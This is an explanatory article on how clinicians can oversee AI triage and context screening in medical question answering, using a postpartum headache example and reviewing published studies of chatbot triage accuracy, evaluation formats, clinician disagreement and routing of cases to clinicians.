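# Clinician oversight of AI triage and context screening in medical question answering

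## The steps of an automated medical answer and the places for a clinician

An automated medical answer is a reply to a health question that a computer program writes for a patient or a member of staff. The program is now usually a large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Some answers go straight to the person who asked, while others go through a doctor, nurse or pharmacist first or follow rules that clinicians wrote beforehand. "Clinician-in-the-loop" is the usual name for any arrangement in which a licensed health professional helps produce, approve or check the output. It covers jobs as different as writing a list of danger signs once a year and reading every message before it goes out.

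In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT every day. Giving each of them one minute with a clinician would take about 83,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Nobody can staff that, so much depends on where in the process clinicians spend their limited time.

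### A question about ibuprofen

Suppose a woman tells a medical chatbot that she has had a headache for three days and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. She does not mention that she gave birth nine days ago.

The question is easy to answer as she worded it. Most adults can take ibuprofen for a few days at the dose on the packet, with the usual cautions about stomach ulcers, kidney disease and certain other medicines. But she has recently given birth, which changes the answer. The CDC, the US public health agency, includes a headache that won't go away or gets worse in its list *Urgent Maternal Warning Signs and Symptoms*, and advises women who have any sign on the list during pregnancy or in the year after delivery to seek medical care immediately. One possible cause is postpartum pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure that can damage organs and lead to seizures. It is most common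 within 48 hours of delivery, but Go Red for Women, the American Heart Association's women's health campaign, warns that it can occur up to six weeks after the birth, even in women whose blood pressure was normal throughout pregnancy. Her headache began around day six, and blood pressure is likely to be highest three to six days after birth, according to *A literature review and best practice advice for second and third trimester*, obstetric guidance from 2021. The peak may come after a woman has left the hospital ward where staff were measuring her blood pressure.

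The ibuprofen is a smaller concern than her blood pressure. *Ibuprofen vs. Acetaminophen After Delivery in Women with Hypertensive Disorders of Pregnancy* notes that women routinely take ibuprofen after childbirth, though there is some concern that drugs of its class raise blood pressure. Obstetric guidance accepts these drugs even for women with pre-eclampsia, unless their blood pressure is uncontrolled or they have kidney disease or a risk of kidney injury. Whether ibuprofen is safe for her therefore depends on her blood pressure, which nobody has measured, and she most needs to get that reading.

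*Computed Tomography Findings of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis* describes a similar real case, in which a 20-year-old woman came to an emergency department with normal vital signs seven days after giving birth. Clinicians had earlier attributed her headache to her spinal anaesthetic and sent her home, where ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol) controlled the pain adequately until it got worse. The report concerns a clot in the veins that drain the brain. Relief from painkillers is not evidence that a headache is harmless, and one normal blood pressure reading would not have shown that hers was.

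### From question to answer

The path from question to advice has six steps: intake, triage, context screening, drafting, release and follow-up. A hospital system may run them as separate programs. A general chatbot may do the middle steps in a single pass, so a clinician has nothing to inspect between them.

**Intake** turns the patient's words, any answers to a form and sometimes records into a description of the case. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect Apple Health and supported medical records to the chatbot. A clinician can choose the questions that every patient gets, or check the entries. In *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*, Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) propose that staff verify any field that could bear on urgency. They based their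 design on a reading of the literature and did not test it on patients.

**Triage** is the sorting of a question or patient by how soon care is needed and from whom. The system takes a case description and assigns an urgency level and a destination, such as an ambulance, a same-day visit, a routine appointment or an automated reply. It may also hand the case to a clinician instead of answering, which is called deferral. Much of the sorting depends on red flags, which are symptoms or facts that suggest serious illness and call for urgent assessment. A clinician can write the list of red flags or assign the urgency level personally. Rehman and colleagues would have software collect the patient's story and a licensed nurse make the final triage decision.

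**Context screening** takes place before the model writes an answer and consists of two checks. The first is whether the system has the facts it needs about the patient (such as age, recent pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines) and whether those facts are correct. In the second, a person or software judges whether the source material is relevant, correct and sufficient. Many systems get this material through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they fetch documents or record excerpts and give them to the model with the question. After screening, the system proceeds to an answer, asks the patient for more information, searches again or hands the case over. A clinician can specify which facts each type of complaint requires, choose which documents the system can search, or read the case and ask for what is missing.

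The two checks can fail separately, but a missing fact tends to lead the system to unsuitable sources. If the system has no record of the birth, it searches for headache and ibuprofen and finds a sound leaflet on them, and checking the leaflet against the question reveals no problem. Triage runs on what the patient said at the start, so when context screening brings out a new fact, the case has to go through triage again. Otherwise the system could record the birth and still treat the woman's case as routine.

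**Drafting** turns the question, the facts, the sources and the developer's instructions into text. The model predicts each fragment of that text from everything that precedes it. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that this process does not guarantee factual consistency. Retrieved documents help by adding better facts to the text from which the model predicts. Clinicians mostly influence this step by writing instructions and templates for it, though a clinician can also write the answer and use the model as an assistant.

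At **release**, the patient receives the draft, an edited version or no message. Public chatbots send the draft immediately. Elsewhere, a clinician may read it first, which is called asynchronous review when it happens after the conversation has ended. Rehman and colleagues would require a clinician to sign off on all discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home from hospital. They report that up to 18% of these instructions from earlier models contained potentially harmful inaccuracies, and that newer models have reduced the risk.

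**Follow-up** uses information about what happened after the answer and leads to further advice, an appointment or a closed case. With a public chatbot, the patient has to arrange it. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found in 2026 that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. In a Gallup survey, 14% of recent users reported that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the previous 30 days, which Gallup projects to 14 million US adults. Neither figure measures how many of the missed visits mattered. Inside a health service, staff can follow up with patients, and Rehman and colleagues want each automated check-in to have a named owner and a target response time. Otherwise, a message from a patient who is getting worse may go unread.

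An error at any of these steps could reach the woman with the headache:

| Step | Error | What happens to her |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The form has fields for allergies and medicines but none for a recent birth | Every later step works on an incomplete case |
| Triage | The system rates a three-day headache as routine | She gets a chat reply instead of urgent assessment |
| Context screening, patient's facts | The system accepts the case as complete | Nobody asks about pregnancy or birth |
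| Context screening, sources | The system has the birth on record but fetches a general leaflet on headaches | The advice suits other adults and leaves out the postpartum warning |
| Drafting | The model has the right guidance and writes only about the dose | She reads correct advice on ibuprofen and nothing about the danger sign |
| Release | A clinician approves the fluent draft without opening her record | The same advice arrives with a professional's approval |
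| Follow-up | No one contacts her the next day | The pain eases, and she waits |

### Four kinds of involvement

Clinicians can act on these steps by setting rules in advance, deciding individual cases, approving outputs or auditing afterwards. Rehman and colleagues include all four in their framework. The four differ mainly in when they happen and in how many patients each hour of a clinician's work affects.

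Before any patient uses the system, a clinician sets its rules, including the red flags, the compulsory questions, the source library and the kinds of case that the system must not answer. A rule might require the system to ask every woman of childbearing age with a headache whether she is pregnant or has given birth in the past year, and to treat a "yes" as urgent. This rule would catch the woman in the example, and it takes no clinician time per patient. But without the compulsory question, a rule that depends on the birth would never apply to her. Rules also cover only what their authors foresaw. The CDC list carries a note that it is not meant to cover every symptom.

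To decide an individual case, a nurse or doctor takes it over and settles the urgency, the destination or the advice. This role also includes live supervision, in which a clinician watches the conversation and can stop it. An experienced nurse might ask about a recent birth on a hunch, without a rule to prompt the question, but getting the case to the nurse is difficult. Emergency physicians cannot reasonably review everything a system generates, so Rehman and colleagues have nurses or quality coordinators review low-risk outputs and physicians review those that are high-risk or in conflict. This division is itself a form of triage, so if the system wrongly rates a case as low-risk, the mistake also keeps the case from a physician.

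At approval, the clinician releases, edits or blocks a drafted answer, and may take on some legal responsibility for the advice by doing so. This works well for catching a wrong dose, which appears in the draft. It works less well for catching the birth, because a draft about ibuprofen can be accurate in every sentence without mentioning it. The reviewer would have to stop and think about who sent the question, which takes longer and is easy to skip on a busy day.

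Auditors review finished cases, usually a sample, to find patterns and change the rules. Under the Rehman framework, medical directors oversee periodic audits and model updates, and hospitals should establish who may switch the system off immediately and on what triggers. Audits help future patients more than those whose cases are reviewed. They are also limited by what the record contains. An auditor who sees a question about a headache and a sensible reply about ibuprofen will probably approve it, and will discover what the system missed only if someone links the conversation to a hospital admission two days later.

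### Counting the errors

Researchers measure triage by comparing the system's ratings with a reference, such as a clinician panel's judgement or the patient's later diagnosis. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 questions, of which 50 are truly urgent.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System rates urgent | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| System rates not urgent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
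| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the system rates urgent, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it rates non-urgent, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Under-triage means rating a case less urgent than it is, which happens to 10 patients here, and over-triage means rating it more urgent than it is, which happens to 95. With more than two urgency levels, a rating can be wrong by one level or by several, and confusing "today" with "tomorrow" is a much smaller error than confusing "ambulance" with "stay at home".

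The meaning of a published error rate depends on its denominator. The 10 under-triaged patients are 20% of the urgent cases but 1% of all cases, and an author could report either number. Overall accuracy is a worse guide. This system is right in 895 cases, or 89.5%, while a program that called every case non-urgent would be right in 95% and miss all 50 urgent patients. Sha and colleagues make the general point that common metrics often fail to reflect clinical risk, since false reassurance and omissions can do harm out of proportion to their number.

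Developers can usually reduce missed urgent cases by making the system more cautious, but this increases false alarms. Suppose it now catches 48 of the 50 urgent cases, while specificity falls to 70%. It then flags 333 cases instead of 135. Clinicians have 198 more cases to read, and 8 of those are urgent. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does and what else the clinicians would have done with the time.

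The woman with the headache could fall in either column of the table. If the reference panel saw only her message, it might well call the case non-urgent, and the system's identical rating would count among the 855 correct ones. If the reference rating came from her full medical record, her case would be one of the 10 misses. A test that treats the written question as the whole case can therefore mark an answer correct even though it leaves her at home with a dangerous headache.

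## How AI sorts medical questions by urgency, and the errors it makes

Every triage system needs a standard for judging how urgent a complaint is, and the simplest design relies on what the model learned in training. A developer can also give the model written guidelines and past cases to read, or have it answer the questions in a nurse guideline one by one while a fixed rule converts the answers into an urgency level. In most published tests, written guidance sharply reduces errors, though part of that improvement comes from how the researchers chose their test cases.

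### Asking the model directly

To have a model sort medical questions by urgency, a developer can give it the patient's text, a list of defined urgency levels, and an instruction to pick one. Hospital tests of these models often use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). A consumer chatbot usually gets no such list, so the patient has to infer the urgency from its advice.

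In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 invented psychiatric cases. Each message contained every fact the chatbot needed. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. The other 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage. They did worst on cases that called for an appointment within a week, rating 19.6% of them correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing.

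Much of this is a problem of thresholds, because the chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency but used different cutoffs between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted a simple relabelling rule to each chatbot, which raised accuracy without reducing the number of emergencies caught. They tested the rules on reworded versions of the same cases, so the correction may not work on new cases. The chatbots' own confidence did not help identify errors, since they reported high confidence in 95.6% of ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies.

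Newer models were not reliably better. In four comparisons of an older and a newer model from the same family, the change in overall accuracy ranged from a drop of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 25, and the change in the share of emergencies caught ranged from a drop of 3.6 points to a gain of 7.1.

Ratings also shift with wording that should make no difference. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether a patient can manage at home, needs to be seen in person, and needs a test or referral. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and MedGemma 27B) are all well behind today's. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority vote 91.7% of the time. The physicians themselves agreed with it 90.5% of the time, a figure raised somewhat by their own votes counting toward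 the majority. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, while missed care varied more by model. On the home-care question, Qwen2.5 recommended unnecessary care less often than several other models but missed far more needed care under some rewordings. DeepSeek-R1 often made both errors on the questions about visits and tests.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the cases with the patient's gender swapped or removed, or in a more emotional or more hesitant tone. The emotional version lowered accuracy by 10 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen2.5. A rewrite can accidentally change the medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0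 for Qwen2.5 and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1. Worried people do write emotionally, so a test that uses only tidy case descriptions probably overstates the models' accuracy.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

Real patients seldom give all their information in the first message. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models more and more of a conversation between a triage nurse and a patient, and asked for an ESI level at five points. The first was after four turns, when the patient had stated the chief complaint (the main reason for coming). The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, and two sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

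The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An error of two levels is penalized four times as heavily as an error of one. The six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record. All six scored lower when given the conversation, and their scores hardly improved after the first four turns. Deleting those opening turns changed the scores at every later point, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. The researchers call this anchoring on the chief complaint.

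On 50 of the conversations, three emergency clinicians and the models could each decide when they had enough information. The clinicians tended to wait, and scored between 0.887 and 0.943. The best model, the larger Gemma 4, scored 0.295, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations, which software had generated from hospital records, included what a triage nurse needs. The models could find this information too. When Srirag and colleagues asked for the red flags in the later turns, Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 in each of the most urgent simulated cases. Yet in the four open models, whose probabilities the researchers could read directly, the probability of the correct urgency level fell by a factor of roughly two to six as the conversation went on.

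Turning on extended reasoning lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both now have successors, which may behave differently. The six models also agreed with each other more than with the reference, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a rating is right.

If the woman with the headache mentions the birth in her fifth message, a system with this weakness will probably keep the rating it gave to a three-day headache.

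Later messages sometimes change an urgency rating, not always for good reasons. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated conversations with triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. But when the simulated user then played the symptoms down, for instance by saying there was no pain or the trip might be wasted, the chatbots lowered the urgency and ended the conversation.

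### Giving the model a guideline

A triage system can use RAG to give the model a guideline while still letting the model choose the urgency level. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built such a system around DeepSeek-V3 at a Hong Kong hospital and tested it on 236 real visits. It retrieves sections of the local triage guidelines, along with similar cases from a store of 3,000 earlier visits that show how the hospital's nurses have applied those guidelines.

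A stricter design takes the final decision away from the model. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, used GPT-5.2 to carry out a commercial set of 314 telephone guidelines that triage nurses already use. The input is a nurse's intake note, and the system works in four steps:

1. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and reasons for calling.
2. A similarity search narrows the 314 guidelines to a few candidates, and the model picks one.
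3. The model answers every question in that guideline "true" or "false" from the note. The questions stand in order of urgency, from those that call for an ambulance down to those that allow care at home.
4. Ordinary software finds the first "true" and returns the destination attached to it. Some answers lead to another guideline, and the process starts again there.

A clinician who doubts the result can see which question decided it.

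The table sets these designs beside plain prompting, together with a third test in which added rules made matters worse.

| Test | Design | Accuracy | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Wong, 236 hospital visits | Model alone | 54.2% | 1.7% | 28.8% |
| | With guidelines and past cases | 80.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Janiszewski and colleagues, 566 written scenarios | Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
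| | Model reads the chosen guideline | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| | Model executes it question by question | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, 10,030 hospital cases | Prompted model | 57.5% | 13.1% | 29.5% |
| | Prompted model with added rules | 42.8% | 29.8% | 27.4% |

(The Hong Kong error rates use three broad bands of urgency, while the accuracy uses all five levels.)

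The jump from 47% to 95% is large partly because the scenarios had 14 possible destinations, some of them similar, and a model without the guidelines has little chance of guessing how to distinguish them. With five broad bands of urgency, the model alone scored 67% and the full system 96%. Most of the gain from 47% to 95% came from having the right guideline, since a model that simply read it scored 90%. Web search raised the score only from 47% to 50%.

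The test also favoured the system because the company behind the guidelines wrote each scenario to exercise one guideline question, a circularity that Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. On two older sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked the detail needed to answer the guideline questions. But patients' own messages often lack that detail too, and the system treats anything the note does not mention as absent. For the woman with the headache, it would mark any question about recent childbirth "false".

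*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built on GPT-4o-mini, that questions patients using one of 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It stays on the same step when a reply is vague or off topic. In tests with simulated patients, it handled 99.1% of replies acceptably. If errors were independent, about 91% of ten-question conversations would have none. The system was less accurate at choosing the flowchart, and handling replies well does not help a patient if the flowchart is wrong. It chose correctly from the patient's opening statement 84.7% of the time, and often chose wrongly when a patient mentioned two related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. The correct flowchart was among the top three search results 95.3% of the time, so Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients all three.

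The results from Heerschap and colleagues show that rules don't necessarily make a system safe. Their rule-augmented tool gave the same ESI level every time they repeated a case, while the plain prompted tool varied. Yet two critical care clinicians rated the plain tool higher on every measure. The rule-augmented tool placed 45.1% of ESI level 1 patients, who need help most urgently, at level 3 or a less urgent level. It under-triaged 58.3% of cases with acute neurological complaints, compared with 26.3% for the plain tool. A rule that is wrong for a patient produces the same error on every run, so a developer who checks only for consistency will miss it.

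### ChatGPT Health and the multiple-choice dispute

The most widely reported test of a consumer product is Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of ChatGPT Health, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, a month after OpenAI launched the product. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team varied details such as race, gender, insurance and whether someone played down the symptoms, which gave 16 versions of each scenario and 960 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases suited to home care. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still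 advised waiting.

The prompts barred clarifying questions and required the chatbot to choose one of four letters: A for home monitoring, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for the emergency department now. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that nobody uses a chatbot like this and ask how much of the failure the format caused.

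Their strongest point is that the 51.6% comes from only four of the 60 scenarios, the ones where D was the sole correct answer. Each was tested in 16 versions, giving 64 responses, of which 33 rated the urgency too low. Two of the four scenarios describe an asthma attack, and the other two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the 51.6% mostly reflects results for one condition. In another 24 scenarios the physicians accepted either C or D, so sending those patients to a doctor within two days counted as correct.

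The evidence on letter answers is less clear. In a first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each of two formats, a forced letter choice and free text. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it all 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation fixes triage errors.

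The researchers then ran the 60 original scenarios through six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, the same two Claude models and the same two Gemini models), and the overall effect reversed:

| Wording and answer format | Accuracy, all 60 scenarios | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
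| Patient-style wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The researchers withdrew the general claim because requiring a model to answer with a letter hurt performance in the first experiment and helped in the second. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found the same inconsistency in small open models. Multiple choice lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two Gemma 3 models and raised that of the larger. In both formats, information about urgency was equally easy to detect inside the models while they processed the case, but it weakened when they chose a letter.

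The 50% in the table also needs careful interpretation. The scorers had rated the advice C in every one of those "misses". In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no meter was available. The scale has no level for "today", so the scorers had to choose between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", and their choice made fairly sensible advice count as under-triage.

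The reply seriously weakens the 51.6% figure, which nobody should quote as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses in everyday use. It does much less to show that the product triages well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. The asthma case without measurements was rated below D in most runs under every format. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, under-triaged only 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark, so the format alone cannot explain a rate of 51.6%. The reply also does not address the over-triage of home-care cases.

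*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites the original study's finding that, in borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were almost twelve times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). Most changes were towards less urgent care. The confidence interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6. The chatbot had to answer with a letter whether or not anyone played down the symptoms, so the letter format cannot fully explain the effect.

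Models also make many errors when they don't have to choose a lettered answer. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the list of urgency levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, accuracy rose only from 53.2% to 58.9%, and over-triage was still the most common error. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) let 11 models answer freely as patients disclosed more, then used GPT-5.5 to sort each reply into one of four actions: ask for more information, self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. They scored the models by macro-F1, an average across the four actions that penalises both missing an action and using it wrongly. Out of a possible 100, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 without instructions, and between 46.9 and 63.4 when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Many of the remaining errors came from recommending care before asking for a missing fact.

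### Why clinicians disagree, and what their labels decide

All these figures depend on a reference label, and clinicians often disagree about the right label. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate their 112 psychiatric cases, with five to eight ratings per case. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same urgency level 63.1% of the time. At least three quarters of the raters agreed in 62 cases, and in another 48 almost all the raters were split between two neighbouring levels. Agreement was lower in the middle of the scale, where the chatbots also did worst.

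Some of this disagreement comes from dividing a continuous risk into steps. Clinicians also differ in how they fill gaps in a short description and how they weigh a wasted trip against a missed emergency. For example, in the asthma case from the ChatGPT Health dispute, the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The physicians who set the label required the emergency department, but the physician who audited the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought another answer was also defensible. The auditor's own judgment of the right urgency fell within the official range for only six of 15 contested replies.

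Disagreement among clinicians limits how accurate a chatbot can appear. A chatbot that rated the psychiatric cases exactly as a typical clinician does would match another clinician's label about 63% of the time, so a score of 60% would be close to the rate at which clinicians agree with each other. Using a consensus label raises this limit but can also change the measured error rate. When Weilnhammer and colleagues defined emergencies as the cases that at least three quarters of the clinicians had rated that way, under-triage rose from 5.5% to 8.1%. Disagreement does not explain every error, since even where the clinicians largely agreed, the chatbots were still least accurate on the cases that could wait up to a week.

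Clinicians agree more when they share a written standard and the same facts. In Hong Kong, two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience each labelled the visits without seeing the original rating, and a third settled their disagreements. The weighted kappa between nurses was 0.887, compared with 0.902 between the retrieval system and the final labels. On 50 of the telephone scenarios, a panel of five nurses chose the correct destination 94.4% of the time. Two nurse editors had already revised or discarded any scenario on which they disagreed, which made the correct answers clearer but removed some of the ambiguous cases that a real service has to handle.

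Comparing triage decisions with patients' later outcomes partly avoids relying on opinion. In Wong and Wong's follow-up data, 130 patients had a serious course of illness. The retrieval system had flagged 124 of them, and the triage nurses had flagged 117. Outcomes are an imperfect standard too, since someone whose chest pain proves harmless may still have needed an urgent examination.

Clinicians therefore shape these systems well before anyone reviews a case. In the telephone test, clinician-written text took GPT-5.2 from 47% to 90%. Clinicians' labels also decide which errors a developer will try to remove. If the panel marks the asthma case D, the developer has a reason to make the system more cautious, and more people with mild attacks will go to hospital. If the panel accepts C, the same advice counts as correct and the developer has no reason to change it. Because the labels have this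 effect, it is worth checking who set them. In the study by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 drafted the labels from real consultations, a doctoral candidate in public health screened the flagged cases, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement.

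## Choosing which questions go to a clinician

After a system rates a question's urgency, it must still answer the question or pass it to a clinician. In selective prediction, the model answers only some cases and withholds its output on the rest. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Higher coverage saves clinicians' time, but the effect of lower coverage on patient safety depends on how well the routing rule finds the cases the model gets wrong and how well clinicians then handle them. Studies usually measure how well the rule finds these cases but assume that clinicians handle them well.

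### Red flags, confidence scores and trained routers

The simplest routing rule is a fixed list of red flags. Rehman and colleagues, whose emergency department framework came up earlier, want hospitals to ask every vendor which conditions make its system stop and notify a licensed clinician. Their examples are unstable vital signs, an altered mental state, a psychiatric crisis, severe illness in a child, pregnancy and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). Clinicians can read and challenge such a list, and it works the same way however confident the model is. But it also sends them many harmless questions, such as a pregnant woman's question about heartburn. Recent childbirth is not among the examples, so the woman with the headache might not be sent to a clinician even if she mentioned the baby.

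A confidence threshold is more flexible. The system answers when its confidence is above a cutoff and defers when it is below. The developer can ask the model for a percentage, read the probability the model assigns to its answer, or have it answer the same question several times and count how often the answers match. These methods help only if confidence drops when the model is wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) points out that an overconfident model lets errors through, while an underconfident one sends clinicians cases it could have handled. Tang and Chen read the medical literature as showing that a model's reported certainty carries little information about whether it is right. The psychiatric triage test described earlier fits this, since the chatbots reported high confidence on every emergency they missed.

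A larger test found that AI systems' stated confidence was a weak signal of whether their answers were correct. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems on 750 audits of hospital records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. When a correct verdict was compared with a wrong one from the same system, the correct one had the higher confidence 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system. Chance would give 50%.

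The more accurate systems were no better at choosing which cases to send to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, but to reach a target of 76% with human review, GPT-5.4 had to send reviewers 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At three minutes a case, that is nearly five more hours of reading per 1,000 cases for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only cutoff that met the researchers' requirement sent every case to a human. A hospital that picks a model by its benchmark accuracy would miss these differences. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* points out that a clinic must also set the cutoff before use and recheck it as the mix of patients changes.

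Developers can combine confidence with other checks. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into diagnostic categories. Their system accepted a category only if confidence was high enough, the symptoms in the note supported it, and a check on the note's language raised no concern. On 5,000 notes that the model had not trained on, the rule accepted 72.3%, and the model was right on 84.4% of those, compared with 71.5% of all the notes. These figures imply that the model was wrong on about 62% of the notes the rule held back. The rule was therefore good at identifying notes that the model was likely to get wrong, though it still accepted roughly 560 wrong categories.

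A developer can also train a second, smaller model to do the routing, which researchers call learning to defer. This router is trained on past cases that include the AI's answer, a clinician's answer and the correct answer, and it learns which kinds of cases each tends to get right. Most of this research uses simulated clinician answers. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real answers from radiologists who had read 324 chest X-rays with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings and the radiologists alone on 91.9%. A router that could choose only between the two also scored 92.0%. When the router could also send a case to a radiologist along with the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a radiologist, either with or without that output.

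The best router reached 97.5% without the X-ray, using only the name of the finding in question, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs, so most of the benefit probably came from learning which reader was best at which finding. A medical question service could try the same with types of complaint, but it would first need a large set of questions that both the model and its clinicians had answered, and few services have one. Because different radiologists had read different images, Sun and colleagues had to pool them into a single average reader, so the result does not show how the router would work with any one radiologist.

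A router that keeps learning after launch gets feedback only on the cases it defers, because a clinician supplies the right answer to those and nobody checks the model's answers to the rest. If the model happens to do well on its first few cases at some confidence level, the router may stop deferring cases at that level, and that mistake would then go undetected. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviewed cases, so that the router defers heavily at first and less as evidence accumulates.

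In a conversation, the system can also wait for more information. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) trained a model to decide, after each stretch of a medical conversation, whether it had enough information to name a diagnosis. On 60 transcribed simulations of emergency calls, its first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time, more often than that of versions that gave a diagnosis once their confidence passed 50%. The paper calls this waiting "deferral", although no clinician takes over the case. Asking the patient is another option, which *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates from calling a clinician because a needless handover can delay care or add to clinicians' work.

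### When two models agree

Another way to find doubtful cases is to give the same question to two models, accept the answer if they agree, and send the question to a person if they don't. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tried this on 300 messages patients had sent to an online doctor service. Each message had one of four labels: self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. They tested five pairs of small models drawn from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

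The two models disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages, depending on the pair. When they agreed, they were right only 54% to 60% of the time overall, and the label they agreed on made a great difference:

| Label that both models chose | Messages per pair | Agreed label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 47–75 | 91–98% |
| Routine visit | 35–61 | 54–63% |
| Urgent clinician review | 57–66 | 24–27% |
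| Emergency care | 18–28 | 45–56% |

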